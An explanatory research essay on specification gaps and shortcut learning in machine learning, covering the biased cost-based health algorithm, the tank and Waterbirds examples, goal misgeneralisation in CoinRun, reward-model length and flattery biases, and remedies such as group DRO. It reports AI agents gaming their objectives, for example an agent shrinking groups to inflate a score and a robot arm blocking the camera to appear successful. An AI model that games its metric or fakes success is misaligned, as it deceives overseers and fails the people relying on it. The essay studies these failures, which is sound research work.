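Revising the score does not always produce a good result. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran experiments to improve a system for sorting items into a hierarchy of groups. The agent raised the coherence score by making the groups smaller, until groups at the deep levels held single items and the hierarchy was useless. The researchers limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability. Even then, none of 15 runs met all three of their criteria. They concluded that the criteria conflicted, a problem that revising the score cannot remove.

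A small error in a training metric can cause a large failure. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent earns a large reward for reaching its goal, but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the reward function also gives a small credit for a step on the way to the goal, the agent does best by staying at that step instead of going on to the goal. It earns an average of a twentieth of the large reward there, which is more than it would average from one full reward followed by the long wait.

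*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes an error that is small on the tested examples from one that is known to be small everywhere. This distinction explains such cases, because an error of the first kind may be much larger for the behaviour that optimisation arrives at. If a measure is never off by more than e, choosing the option with the best score loses at most 2e, because the measure can overrate the chosen option by e and underrate the best one by e. In the counterexample, the misplaced credit is small compared with the large reward but large compared with anything the agent can earn on average.

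### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) measured a specification gap in a commercial product used by US health systems. Outside researchers can rarely examine such a product closely, but this group had the algorithm's inputs and outputs, the quantity it predicted, and the patients' health records.

Health systems use algorithms of this type to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million Americans a year. This one used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs the next year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the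 programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider it for those above the 55th.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, all insured, from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm predicted costs about equally accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia, so the gap did not come only from how doctors record diagnoses.

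Black and white patients could have the same costs but different levels of illness because cost depends on access to care as well as need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several likely reasons, including transport, demands from jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination. A programme that picks the costliest patients is therefore partly selecting for access. Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme includes this situation, in which a measure has an additional cause that its users ignore.

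To estimate the effect on who was selected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In this simulation, which did not involve retraining the algorithm, the Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows how far the original selection was from treating equally ill patients equally, with illness measured by the number of chronic conditions.

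The researchers also tested other labels. They trained three new predictors in the same way on two-thirds of the data and compared them on the remaining third. One predicted total cost, one predicted the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% Black when it was chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions predictor was somewhat worse at identifying costly patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost predictor.

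Doctors could correct the algorithm, but they corrected little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer then found the same bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Working with the researchers, it found that a label combining cost and health removed more than four-fifths of the bias on one measure. NIHCM, a US health-care research organisation, says such improvements are measured by how many more chronic conditions Black patients have than White patients with the same score. The national result helps distinguish the two faults. A shortcut that depended on a peculiarity of one hospital should have weakened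 or disappeared in data from across the country, but this problem persisted until the label changed.

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. People who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses, so the count may understate how ill they are. The researchers also did not measure how many patients were harmed by missing a place in care management. Care management works mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that bring people to hospital, but it is not an emergency service.

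### Which fault is more dangerous

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen ranks wrong objectives as a worse problem than biased data. Branwen calls biased data self-limiting because, in a system that keeps learning, the mistakes it causes become new examples that help correct the system. But a better algorithm makes the problem of a wrong objective worse, because it pursues that objective more effectively. Branwen's examples include a simulated racing boat that circled to hit targets for points and never finished the race, and a simulated robot arm that learned to stop between the camera and its goal, where it only looked as if it had arrived.

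The hospital algorithm supports the part of this argument about labels. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that because Black patients cost less at the same level of illness, an accurate prediction of cost must be a biased prediction of health. They fitted their own cost predictor to this hospital's patients, and Black patients made up 14.1% of its highest-risk group, compared with 17.7% of the commercial algorithm's. This fits Branwen's claim, but the figures come from different sets of patients, and the researchers did not design the comparison to test it.

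Branwen also counts a metric that ignores the consequences of errors as a wrong objective, but the argument is weaker here because better optimisation eventually fixes the problem. As the caller software approaches perfect accuracy, misses and false alarms both disappear, so how the metric weighed them stops mattering. Branwen says such metrics are far more common than serious dataset bias, but gives no count of either.

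The claim that biased data is self-limiting holds only if someone notices the mistakes. Suppose the software that rates emergency calls relies on a shortcut and marks a heart attack as not urgent. No ambulance goes, and unless someone follows up, nobody records an emergency. The miss may even enter the next training set as a correct answer. The held-out test shows nothing wrong either, so the shortcut can go unnoticed for years if conditions stay similar. Anyone who reads how the system works can at least see a wrong objective.

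But people can read an objective and still not see what is wrong with it. The use of cost was well known in health care. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues could show the harm of using cost only because they could compare the algorithm's scores with health records. Branwen's ranking seems most convincing for systems that act on the world and search hard for high scores, as the boat did. For software that sorts callers or patients, the fault that takes longer to find may be more dangerous.

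In June 2015 Google Photos labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, and Google did not explain how it happened. Branwen suggests that the training photographs may have included too few Black faces, that the training metric may have penalized this mistake no more than any other, or both. More varied photographs would have made the mistake rarer, and a heavier penalty would have made the software less likely to use the label in doubtful cases.

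## Why training selects the weather instead of the tank

In the tank story, a rule about clouds fits the photographs just as well as a rule about tanks, so only the training procedure can explain why a network learns the rule about clouds. Theorists have found several reasons why training can lead to a confound such as the weather. The simplest applies when the confound predicts the label better than the object does.

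### A confound that predicts better than the object

Suppose camouflage hides some tanks and some bushes look like tanks, so that the shapes in a photo agree with its label only 90% of the time. Brightness agrees with the label 95% of the time, because the photographers mostly caught the tanks on dull days and the empty woods on bright ones. Half of the photos show tanks. Suppose also that the two cues err independently, so that within each class a photo with misleading shapes is no more likely than any other to have misleading brightness. Out of 1,000 photos we then expect:

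| | Brightness right | Brightness wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shape right | 855 | 45 |
| Shape wrong | 95 | 5 |

The best way to combine independent cues is to weight each by the logarithm of its odds of being right. Shape gets ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and brightness gets ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The rule adds the weights of the cues that point to a tank, subtracts the weights of those that point to an empty wood, and outputs "tank" if the total is positive. Training a rule of this form on the usual loss, with enough photos, produces the same weights.

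Because 2.94 is greater than 2.20, the combined rule follows brightness whenever brightness and shape disagree. They disagree on 140 photos, and brightness is right on 95 of them, so the combined rule gets 950 of the 1,000 photos right, compared with 900 for shape alone. Following brightness is the correct choice for anyone who will only ever see photos like these.

In the field, brightness carries no information about tanks, so it agrees with shape only half the time. Shape alone is still right in 90% of photos. The combined rule is right 90% of the time when the cues agree and 10% of the time when they disagree, so it scores 50% overall. Choosing by held-out accuracy would therefore select the wrong rule, because the combined rule scores 95% on that test and shape alone scores 90%.

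Balanced photography removes the problem. If the photographers take equal numbers of pictures of tanks and of empty woods in each kind of weather, brightness matches the label half the time, and its weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The rule then uses only shape and scores 90% in both places. The held-out score has fallen by five points, although the detector has improved. The balance doesn't have to be perfect, because shape outweighs brightness once brightness matches the label less than 90% of the time. But this margin for error shrinks with several confounds. Two independent ones that each match the label 80% of the time have a weight of 1.39 apiece, or 2.77 together, and can outweigh shape when both point the other way.

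*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that training can leave a model less accurate on one group, even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, if that group's examples are more complex for the model. Tanks in snow might therefore remain harder to find than tanks on grass, no matter how many photos of each the Army collects.

### Simpler features come first

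Training selects brightness in this example because it predicts the label more accurately. Often a confound has no such advantage, because the object alone is enough to determine the label. Networks may still rely on the confound partly because of simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. Researchers had mostly considered this tendency helpful, since simple rules often work well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) investigated its possible harms in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*.

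One measure of a feature's simplicity is the number of straight pieces in the simplest boundary that separates the classes as well as the feature allows. Brightness needs one piece, a cutoff with the tank photos on the darker side and the photos of empty woods on the lighter side. A feature needs two if one class has middling values and the other has values at both extremes. A tank's outline presumably needs far more, because it can appear anywhere in the picture and at any angle.

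Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer, a layer of units between the input and the output. Each example consists of d numbers. Cutting the range of the first number at one point separates the classes, while the second number needs two cuts. Either number alone is enough to label every example correctly, and the rest are noise. After a few training steps, the network almost never errs on new examples of the same kind. Its weights on the first number are then roughly √d times as large as those on the second, which have barely moved from their random starting values. The proof assumes small starting weights, the hinge loss function, and a number of examples that grows at least as fast as d².

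Experiments with larger networks gave the same result. The researchers made pictures with a handwritten digit above a photo of a vehicle, pairing every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify the pictures perfectly. Shuffling the vehicles among the pictures had no effect on their answers, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The networks could have used the vehicles, since one of the four designs reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

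In another experiment, the simple feature agreed with the label 95% of the time, and each of several complex features agreed 100%. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on held-out data. Networks trained without it scored 100%. Simplicity bias therefore lowered accuracy even on data like the training data, so the networks can't have used the simple feature because it was the better predictor.

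A network that ignores shape also gives less warning when it starts to fail. In the brightness-and-shape example, the two cues conflict in 14% of the held-out photos and 50% of the field photos. The combined rule would therefore be less confident in the field, and an operator might notice. A network that has learned only brightness stays just as confident. Shah and colleagues point out that methods for detecting distribution shift from a network's outputs may fail for this reason.

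They conjecture that these results hold widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier evidence for simplicity bias came from partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias under it, but again only for networks with one hidden layer.

### How an easy feature holds back the others

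A network that learns the weather first may never learn the tank, and gradient starvation is one reason. For each photo, the margin m is the network's score in favour of the right answer, which is negative when the network is wrong. The usual loss for that photo is ln(1 + e^−m), and the photo's influence on the network's weights is scaled by 1/(1 + e^m). This factor is 0.5 when m is 0 and 0.05 when m is 2.94, so photos that the network already classifies correctly and confidently have almost no further influence on training.

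In the brightness-and-shape example, the average push towards using shape starts at 0.4. If the network learns brightness first, that push falls to 0.076 by the time the weight on brightness reaches 2.94. Half of what remains comes from the 5% of photos in which brightness is misleading. Those photos keep the push from fading to zero, so given enough time the weight on shape would still reach 2.20. The tank story has no such photos, so the push towards shape fades away as the network becomes more confident about the clouds.

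The term comes from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They analysed examples that all contain one feature while only some contain a second, and found that the common feature slows the learning of the rarer one. For a tank detector, the common feature might be the sky and the rarer one a visible gun barrel.

In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues proved that the effect can remain after training ends. Their theorem assumes two classes, the usual loss plus a penalty on large weights, and a network so wide that its output changes almost in proportion to changes in its weights. It also assumes two features of unequal strength that are slightly entangled, so that learning one affects the other. Under these assumptions, making the stronger feature stronger reduces the fully trained network's response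 to the weaker one.

A small change in the data can make a network ignore a feature it would otherwise use. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane, where the two classes overlapped slightly from left to right. The network learned a curved boundary that used both directions. When they moved the classes just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal direction. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary. The researchers add that starvation can be useful, because if the dominant feature is as reliable in use as it was in training, ignoring weaker features protects the network from overfitting.

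### Margins and memorised photos

Neither explanation covers a confound that is less reliable than the object and no simpler. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied this case using tasks made as easy as possible. The object always determines the label, a straight boundary is enough to separate the classes, and the object varies in the same way in training and in use. The confound takes only two values, is given to the program separately from the object, and is independent of the object within each class.

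The simplest such task, in tank terms, has four kinds of photo: tanks under cloud, tanks in sun, empty woods in sun and empty woods under cloud. All tanks look alike, and so do all empty woods. The max-margin classifier is the boundary that is as far as possible from every training example. Here it doesn't use the weather at all, even if nearly all the tanks are under cloud.

The result changes when objects vary, as real ones do. The max-margin classifier is also the one with the smallest weights that gives every photo a margin of at least 1. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the weights have to grow as photos are added, and they suspect this is because larger collections contain more hard cases. Suppose 950 photos have the usual weather for their class and 50 have the opposite. Sorting all 1,000 by shape takes large weights, but a classifier can sort the 950 with one extra weight on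 the weather and the other 50 with much smaller weights on shape. This second solution has smaller weights overall, so the max-margin classifier uses the weather.

The theorem limits how much weight the model gives the confound, which here is the weather. Let r be the size of the weights needed to sort the minority by shape, divided by the size needed for the whole collection. If the confound takes the values +1 and −1, its weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. When r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Changing the weather in a photo with a margin of 1 then reduces the margin by at least 1.2, so the answer becomes wrong. As the weather becomes balanced, r approaches 1 and the upper limit falls to zero, so the model stops relying on the weather.

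Even where the max-margin classifier would ignore the weather, training may stop long before it reaches that classifier. If the weather matches the label in a share p of the photos, the first training steps change the weight on the weather in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.9 when p is 0.95 and zero when p is 0.5. Later steps undo this very slowly. The weather's influence relative to the object's shrinks roughly as 1/ln t, where t is the number of training steps, so it takes about a million steps to fall to half its value at step 1,000.

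To isolate this second effect, the researchers started with a balanced collection and copied the majority photos until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Copies don't change which boundary has the largest margin, but networks trained on the enlarged collection relied more on the confound. The researchers also proved that without either imbalance there is no failure, but the proof covers only linear classifiers on these easy tasks. They stress that even these tasks involve more than one mechanism of failure.

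Memorisation is another reason training can favour the weather when the object is a noisy cue, as camouflaged tanks are. A modern network usually has enough adjustable numbers to fit every training photo, including those that its main rule gets wrong. In the brightness-and-shape example, a network that follows brightness has to memorise 50 exceptions in every 1,000 photos, while one that follows shape has to memorise 100. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues argue in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) that training favours the rule with fewer exceptions, because memorising exceptions requires larger weights and training tends towards small ones.

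They proved this for a linear model that takes one number for the object, one for the confound, and many noise numbers that it can use to memorise examples. The proof assumes that the confound is a much cleaner signal than the object, and that the minority, where the confound points the wrong way, contains at least 100 examples but makes up no more than one in 2,001 training examples. With enough noise numbers, the error in the worst group is at least two-thirds, which is worse than guessing. A model without the noise numbers can keep that error below a quarter if training gives the minority extra weight.

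A simulation with a 10% minority showed the same pattern. As the model grew, its average error fell, but its error in the worst group rose from a low of 28.5% to about 55%. When the groups were balanced, larger models did better in the worst group too. Small networks are not necessarily safe, though. The harm from size appeared when training gave extra weight to the minority, but with ordinary training, models of every size did badly in the worst group.

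### Two results from 2026

Most of these theorems concern linear models, or networks that behave almost like them. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) followed a genuinely non-linear network from its random start to the end of training. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard training method, which adjusts the network after each small batch of examples.

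An example is a row of d values, each either +1 or −1. The label depends only on whether the first two values differ, a relation called exclusive or (XOR). Neither value alone helps predict the label, so the network has to combine them. The third value is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a small share λ of examples. The other values are random.

The shortcut moves the network in the right direction from the start, while the initial push towards XOR is smaller by a factor of about √d. Both then grow in proportion to their size, so the shortcut gets much larger first. Once it gives most examples a comfortable margin, those examples push the network less and XOR stops growing, much as in gradient starvation. The network's accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and zero on the exceptions as d increases, when it is trained on about as much data as it would need to learn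 XOR without the shortcut.

The full proof requires λ, the share of exceptions, to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows. For fixed λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and an idealised analysis of a single unit. In the simulations, with enough exceptions, some units eventually learned XOR while others kept the shortcut. In the analysis, the shortcut's score settles at ln((1 − λ)/λ), which for λ = 5% is 2.94, the same as the weight on brightness in the earlier example. XOR then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is 0.28 when 5% of examples are exceptions and 0.014 when 0.1% are, so making exceptions fifty times rarer slows the learning of the real rule twentyfold.

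Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, explain the same preference by how fast a network learns different patterns. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, describes how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In a very wide network, the kernel stays fixed, and one can split the network's output into patterns, called eigenfunctions, that the network learns independently. It learns each pattern at a speed proportional to a number called the pattern's eigenvalue, so a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue takes a tenth of the time to learn.

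Lim and colleagues assume a linear network and data that fall into clusters, with most examples in clusters that fit the confound. The large clusters' patterns have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. These patterns also keep more influence after training if the examples within a cluster vary. For two clusters with 45% of the data each and two with 5% each, all at distance 1 from the origin and with a variance of 0.1, their formula gives the large clusters a weight of 0.82 and the small ones 0.33. With no variance, all four would have a weight of 1. This version of the formula assumes that the clusters lie in unrelated directions, which is doubtful for tanks under cloud and tanks in sun, since both contain tanks.

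Lim and colleagues also test whether large margins are the whole cause. Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed penalising large outputs to stop a network from learning one feature at the expense of the others. Lim and colleagues prove that in a linear network, as this penalty grows, the boundary approaches the one produced by training on squared error, which still leans towards the larger clusters. So controlling the margin may help, but it isn't always enough.

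The XOR proof covers only networks with two layers of weights, inputs that take two values, one real rule and one shortcut. It also assumes that training starts from random weights. An engineer with few photographs would normally start from a network that already detects shapes, which is one reason Branwen doubts that the tank mistake would happen today. Lim and colleagues did examine such a network, a pretrained ResNet-18, on photographs of birds and faces. The labels it tended to learn matched the patterns it learns fastest better than the true labels did. This is encouraging for the theory, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction because the researchers picked those labels by hand after looking at the network's answers.

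### Equal scores, different rules

In the brightness-and-shape example, the worse rule gets the higher held-out score. If brightness agreed with the label 90% of the time, as shape does, the two rules would score the same.

| Rule | Held-out photos | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness only | 90% | 50% |
| Both equally, tossing a coin when they disagree | 90% | 70% |
| Shape only | 90% | 90% |

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification. The data and the training metric allow many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. Which of these models the developers get may depend on training's tendency towards simple rules or small weights, or even on the random numbers it started from. Two teams could use the same training procedure, report the same score, and deliver detectors of very different quality without either having made a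 mistake.

To choose between the three rules, the developers need a test in which brightness doesn't predict tanks, and they can design one only if they have thought of brightness. If they haven't, they could still train several copies from different random starts and compare their answers on unlabelled field photos. Disagreement would show that the training data allowed more than one rule, but agreement would be less informative, since simplicity bias could lead every copy to the same shortcut.

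### How strong the confound must be

Each of these results depends on quantities that vary between datasets. With a single confound, brightness outweighed shape once it agreed with the label 90% of the time, because shape was also right 90% of the time. A clearer view of the tanks would have raised that threshold. Sagawa and colleagues' theorem applies only when the minority is at most one in 2,001 examples, though their simulations show harm at one in ten. Shah and colleagues' networks relied on a feature that was right 95% of the time and made no use of better ones, but the researchers had built the data to make this feature far simpler than the rest.

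The theory predicts what training will do given such numbers. It can't predict how often photographs, hospital scans or emergency calls contain a confound that strong, or how often the confound stops matching the label once the system is in use. A confound that keeps matching the label doesn't reduce accuracy, and if nobody has noticed a confound, its strength is unknown and can't be put into a formula.

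## Laboratory experiments with planted shortcuts and attempts to prevent them

Researchers can avoid the problem of an unknown confound by planting one themselves. They can then break its link with the label to see whether a trained system depended on it.

### Wolves in the snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Marco Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, which they picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

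Ribeiro's group made this classifier bad on purpose, to find out whether people would notice. Nikolaychuk leaves this out, as does *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), which lists the classifier's shortcut among those common in popular datasets.

Ribeiro's group showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight answers were right. In the other two, the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the same pictures with the parts that had most influenced each answer marked, and repeated the questions.

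| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

More than a third of the students trusted the classifier at first, although they had studied the subject and both mistakes suggested that it was relying on snow. The explanations seem to have helped a lot. But the sample was small, and no comparison group answered twice without seeing the explanations, so we can't tell how much of the change came from looking again.

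Another experiment in the same paper shows that the worse of two classifiers can score higher on a held-out test. The task was to sort internet messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, but the messages contained headers and authors' names that revealed the answer. A classifier trained on the full messages scored 94.0% on held-out messages but only 57.3% on websites about the two subjects. After the researchers removed many of the misleading words and retrained it, it scored 88.6% on the messages and 69.0% on the websites. People with no training in machine learning could also improve the classifier. They looked at lists of the words that had most influenced it and chose the ones that seemed irrelevant to religion to be deleted. After three rounds of under four minutes each, the classifier was noticeably better on the websites, which they had never seen.

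### Birds on the wrong background

For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds, a set of pictures that has become a standard test for shortcuts. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto photographs of water (oceans and natural lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). They labeled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each group appears on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

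In the test set, half of each kind of bird appears on each background, so that there are enough pictures of the unusual combinations to measure accuracy on them. To calculate average accuracy, the researchers weighted the four combinations by how common they are in the training set. A standard image network trained normally had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. A group of 56 pictures makes up 1.2% of the training set, so getting two in five pictures from that group wrong lowers the weighted average by less than half a percentage point.

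A network that used only the background would misclassify every waterbird on land, so a score of 60.0% means that this one had learned a good deal about birds. But it had learned about backgrounds first. When the researchers stopped ordinary training after one pass through the pictures, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. The fully trained network classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It had presumably memorised some of those 56, since it was much less accurate on new pictures of the same kind.

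The researchers used a network already trained on a large general collection of photographs. This earlier training is one of Branwen's safeguards, but it did not prevent the shortcut here, perhaps because a network that already recognises many things can also recognise water and forest.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

A classifier that relies on a shortcut gives wrong answers, but an agent, which chooses a series of actions, can skilfully carry out a whole plan for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for some results.

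Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game with a built-in confound. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes levels in which the agent starts at the far left and the only coin is at the far right, with obstacles between them that kill the agent on contact. The designers wanted to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels, so the game can generate as many different levels as needed, but the coin is at the far right in all of them.

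Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin, and it learned to play well. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it, avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. Langosco and colleagues consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence because the agent can use all its skill to pursue the wrong goal.

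Counting the collected coins alone could have hidden the problem. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent kept moving right past the coin instead of seeking it out, and mostly picked up coins that happened to be in its way.

The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been, instead of simply moving right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time. The training software has two learning parts, one that chooses actions and one that estimates how much reward is still to come. Oddly, the second part gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so the two parts had learned different wrong goals from the same coin rewards.

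Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at going for it, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

Making 2% of the levels exceptions helped a lot here, although 5% was not enough to fix the bird classifier. One likely reason is that a network can memorise 56 pictures, whereas 2% of 100,000 levels would be 2,000 levels, each of which takes many decisions to play. But 2% is not a general rule. In another game, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the mouse continued to rely on the location until the region was quite large.

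In two further experiments, the wrong goal was an object instead of a place. An agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The researchers had not intended colour or shape to matter more, and the training levels provided no basis for choosing between them. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which took one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

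The reward was correct in all of these experiments, so none of them had a specification gap. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that exploits a badly chosen reward scores highly on it, while these agents scored poorly on the reward they were trained on.

### Programs that score a language model's answers

Both faults can occur together when developers train language models. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices. The reward model then scores the language model's answers, and developers train the language model further to get higher scores.

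Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe how a reward model can learn to reward traits that the preferred answers happen to share. Besides the preference for length that Gao, Schulman and Hilton described, a model may learn to reward agreement if the preferred answers mostly agree with the user, and then rank a flattering answer above a correct one. It can also associate a topic such as food with a positive tone, whatever the answer says about it. These confounds come with the human choices and aren't planted, so researchers know less about them than about a background they pasted in themselves.

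The usual reward model gives each answer a score r and calculates the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as:

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a reward model scores a short, correct answer one point higher than a long, wrong one for content, but adds two points to the wrong answer for its length. The wrong answer then scores one point higher overall, and the reward model gives a 73% probability that people would prefer it.

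Length is a shortcut for the reward model, because more varied human comparisons would teach it to ignore length. The same error is a specification gap for the language model, because its training metric is the reward model's score. More practice questions would only make the language model better at writing long answers. Fixing the error requires changing the human comparisons or how the reward model learns from them.

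Ye and colleagues take the second approach. Their method, PRISM, penalises a reward model during training if its scores rise and fall with features such as length and tone. It can handle several features at once, and they report that it makes reward models more accurate on comparisons unlike the training data. However, someone has to name each feature in advance and supply a way to measure it, such as a word count or another language model's judgement of tone.

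### Remedies and what they require

Most remedies for shortcuts also require some knowledge of the confound. The most direct remedy sorts the training examples into groups by label and confound (four groups for Waterbirds) and makes the small groups count for more. The simplest version trains on examples from each group equally often.

A more elaborate version, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), gives each group a weight and adjusts it during training. After an example from a group, the software multiplies that group's weight by e^(ηL), where L is the loss on the example and η is a small constant, and rescales all the weights so that they add to 1. It then changes the network in proportion to the group's new weight. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence, and training reduces the worst group's loss instead of the average.

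Sagawa and colleagues compared these methods on Waterbirds, after trying out a range of settings for each:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Each group equally often | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Average accuracy fell a little because the background helps with most of the pictures. An ambulance service might accept that trade-off, but a developer who chose a training method by average accuracy would pick ordinary training.

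Group DRO helps little when a network memorises its training pictures, because every group's training loss is then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. With standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst group. When the researchers stopped training after one pass through the pictures, before the network could memorise much, group DRO reached 88.3% and ordinary training 25.0%.

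Grouping the training data can help a lot even when the groups are based on an informed guess about the confound. In another test on the celebrity photographs, the researchers grouped people by whether they wore lipstick instead of by sex, and added four irrelevant attributes, including glasses and smiling. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training.

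Deep feature reweighting, which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2023, takes less computation because it retrains only the network's last layer. They assume that the earlier layers have learned to detect both the bird and the background, and that the last layer gives the background too much weight. Retraining that layer on a small set with equal numbers from every group should correct this. The smallest group limits the size of the set, and the Waterbirds training pictures include only 56 of waterbirds on land, so a set drawn equally from the four groups could contain at most 224. Delzer and Bender also note that the method works better with pictures that the network has not already trained on. It can do little if the network never learned to detect the object, which may have been true of Shah and colleagues' networks that sorted pictures by digits and ignored the vehicles.

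Other methods try to find the exceptions without group labels. Just Train Twice, from 2021, trains a weak first model and gives extra weight to the examples it gets wrong, on the assumption that these are mostly exceptions to the shortcut. The first model is kept weak because a network that classified every Waterbirds training picture correctly would leave no misclassified examples to reweight. Developers still need some group labels to choose the settings, according to *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026).

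None of these methods would have helped in the tank story, because every photograph fit the pattern and there were no exceptions to give more weight to.

Invariant risk minimisation instead uses differences between sources of data, and tries to restrict a model to features whose link to the label is the same in every source. Suppose one camp photographed 95% of its tanks under cloud and another 70%. The link between weather and label would differ between the camps but the link between the tank's outline and the label would not, so the method should favour the outline. If both camps had followed the same schedule, though, the weather would look as stable as the outline.

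Delzer and Bender describe counterfactual knowledge distillation, a method that can work even when the training data contains no exceptions to the shortcut. An image generator changes each picture slightly until the classifier changes its answer, and a person then checks whether the object really changed. For the tank detector, the generator might brighten the sky behind a tank until the answer became "no tank". The person would see that the tank was still there, and the picture would go into the training set as a tank in sunshine. The method requires a generator that can make realistic changes and a person who can recognise the object in a great many pictures. In experiments, researchers can replace that person with a program that already gives the right answers, but developers working on a new problem don't have such a program.

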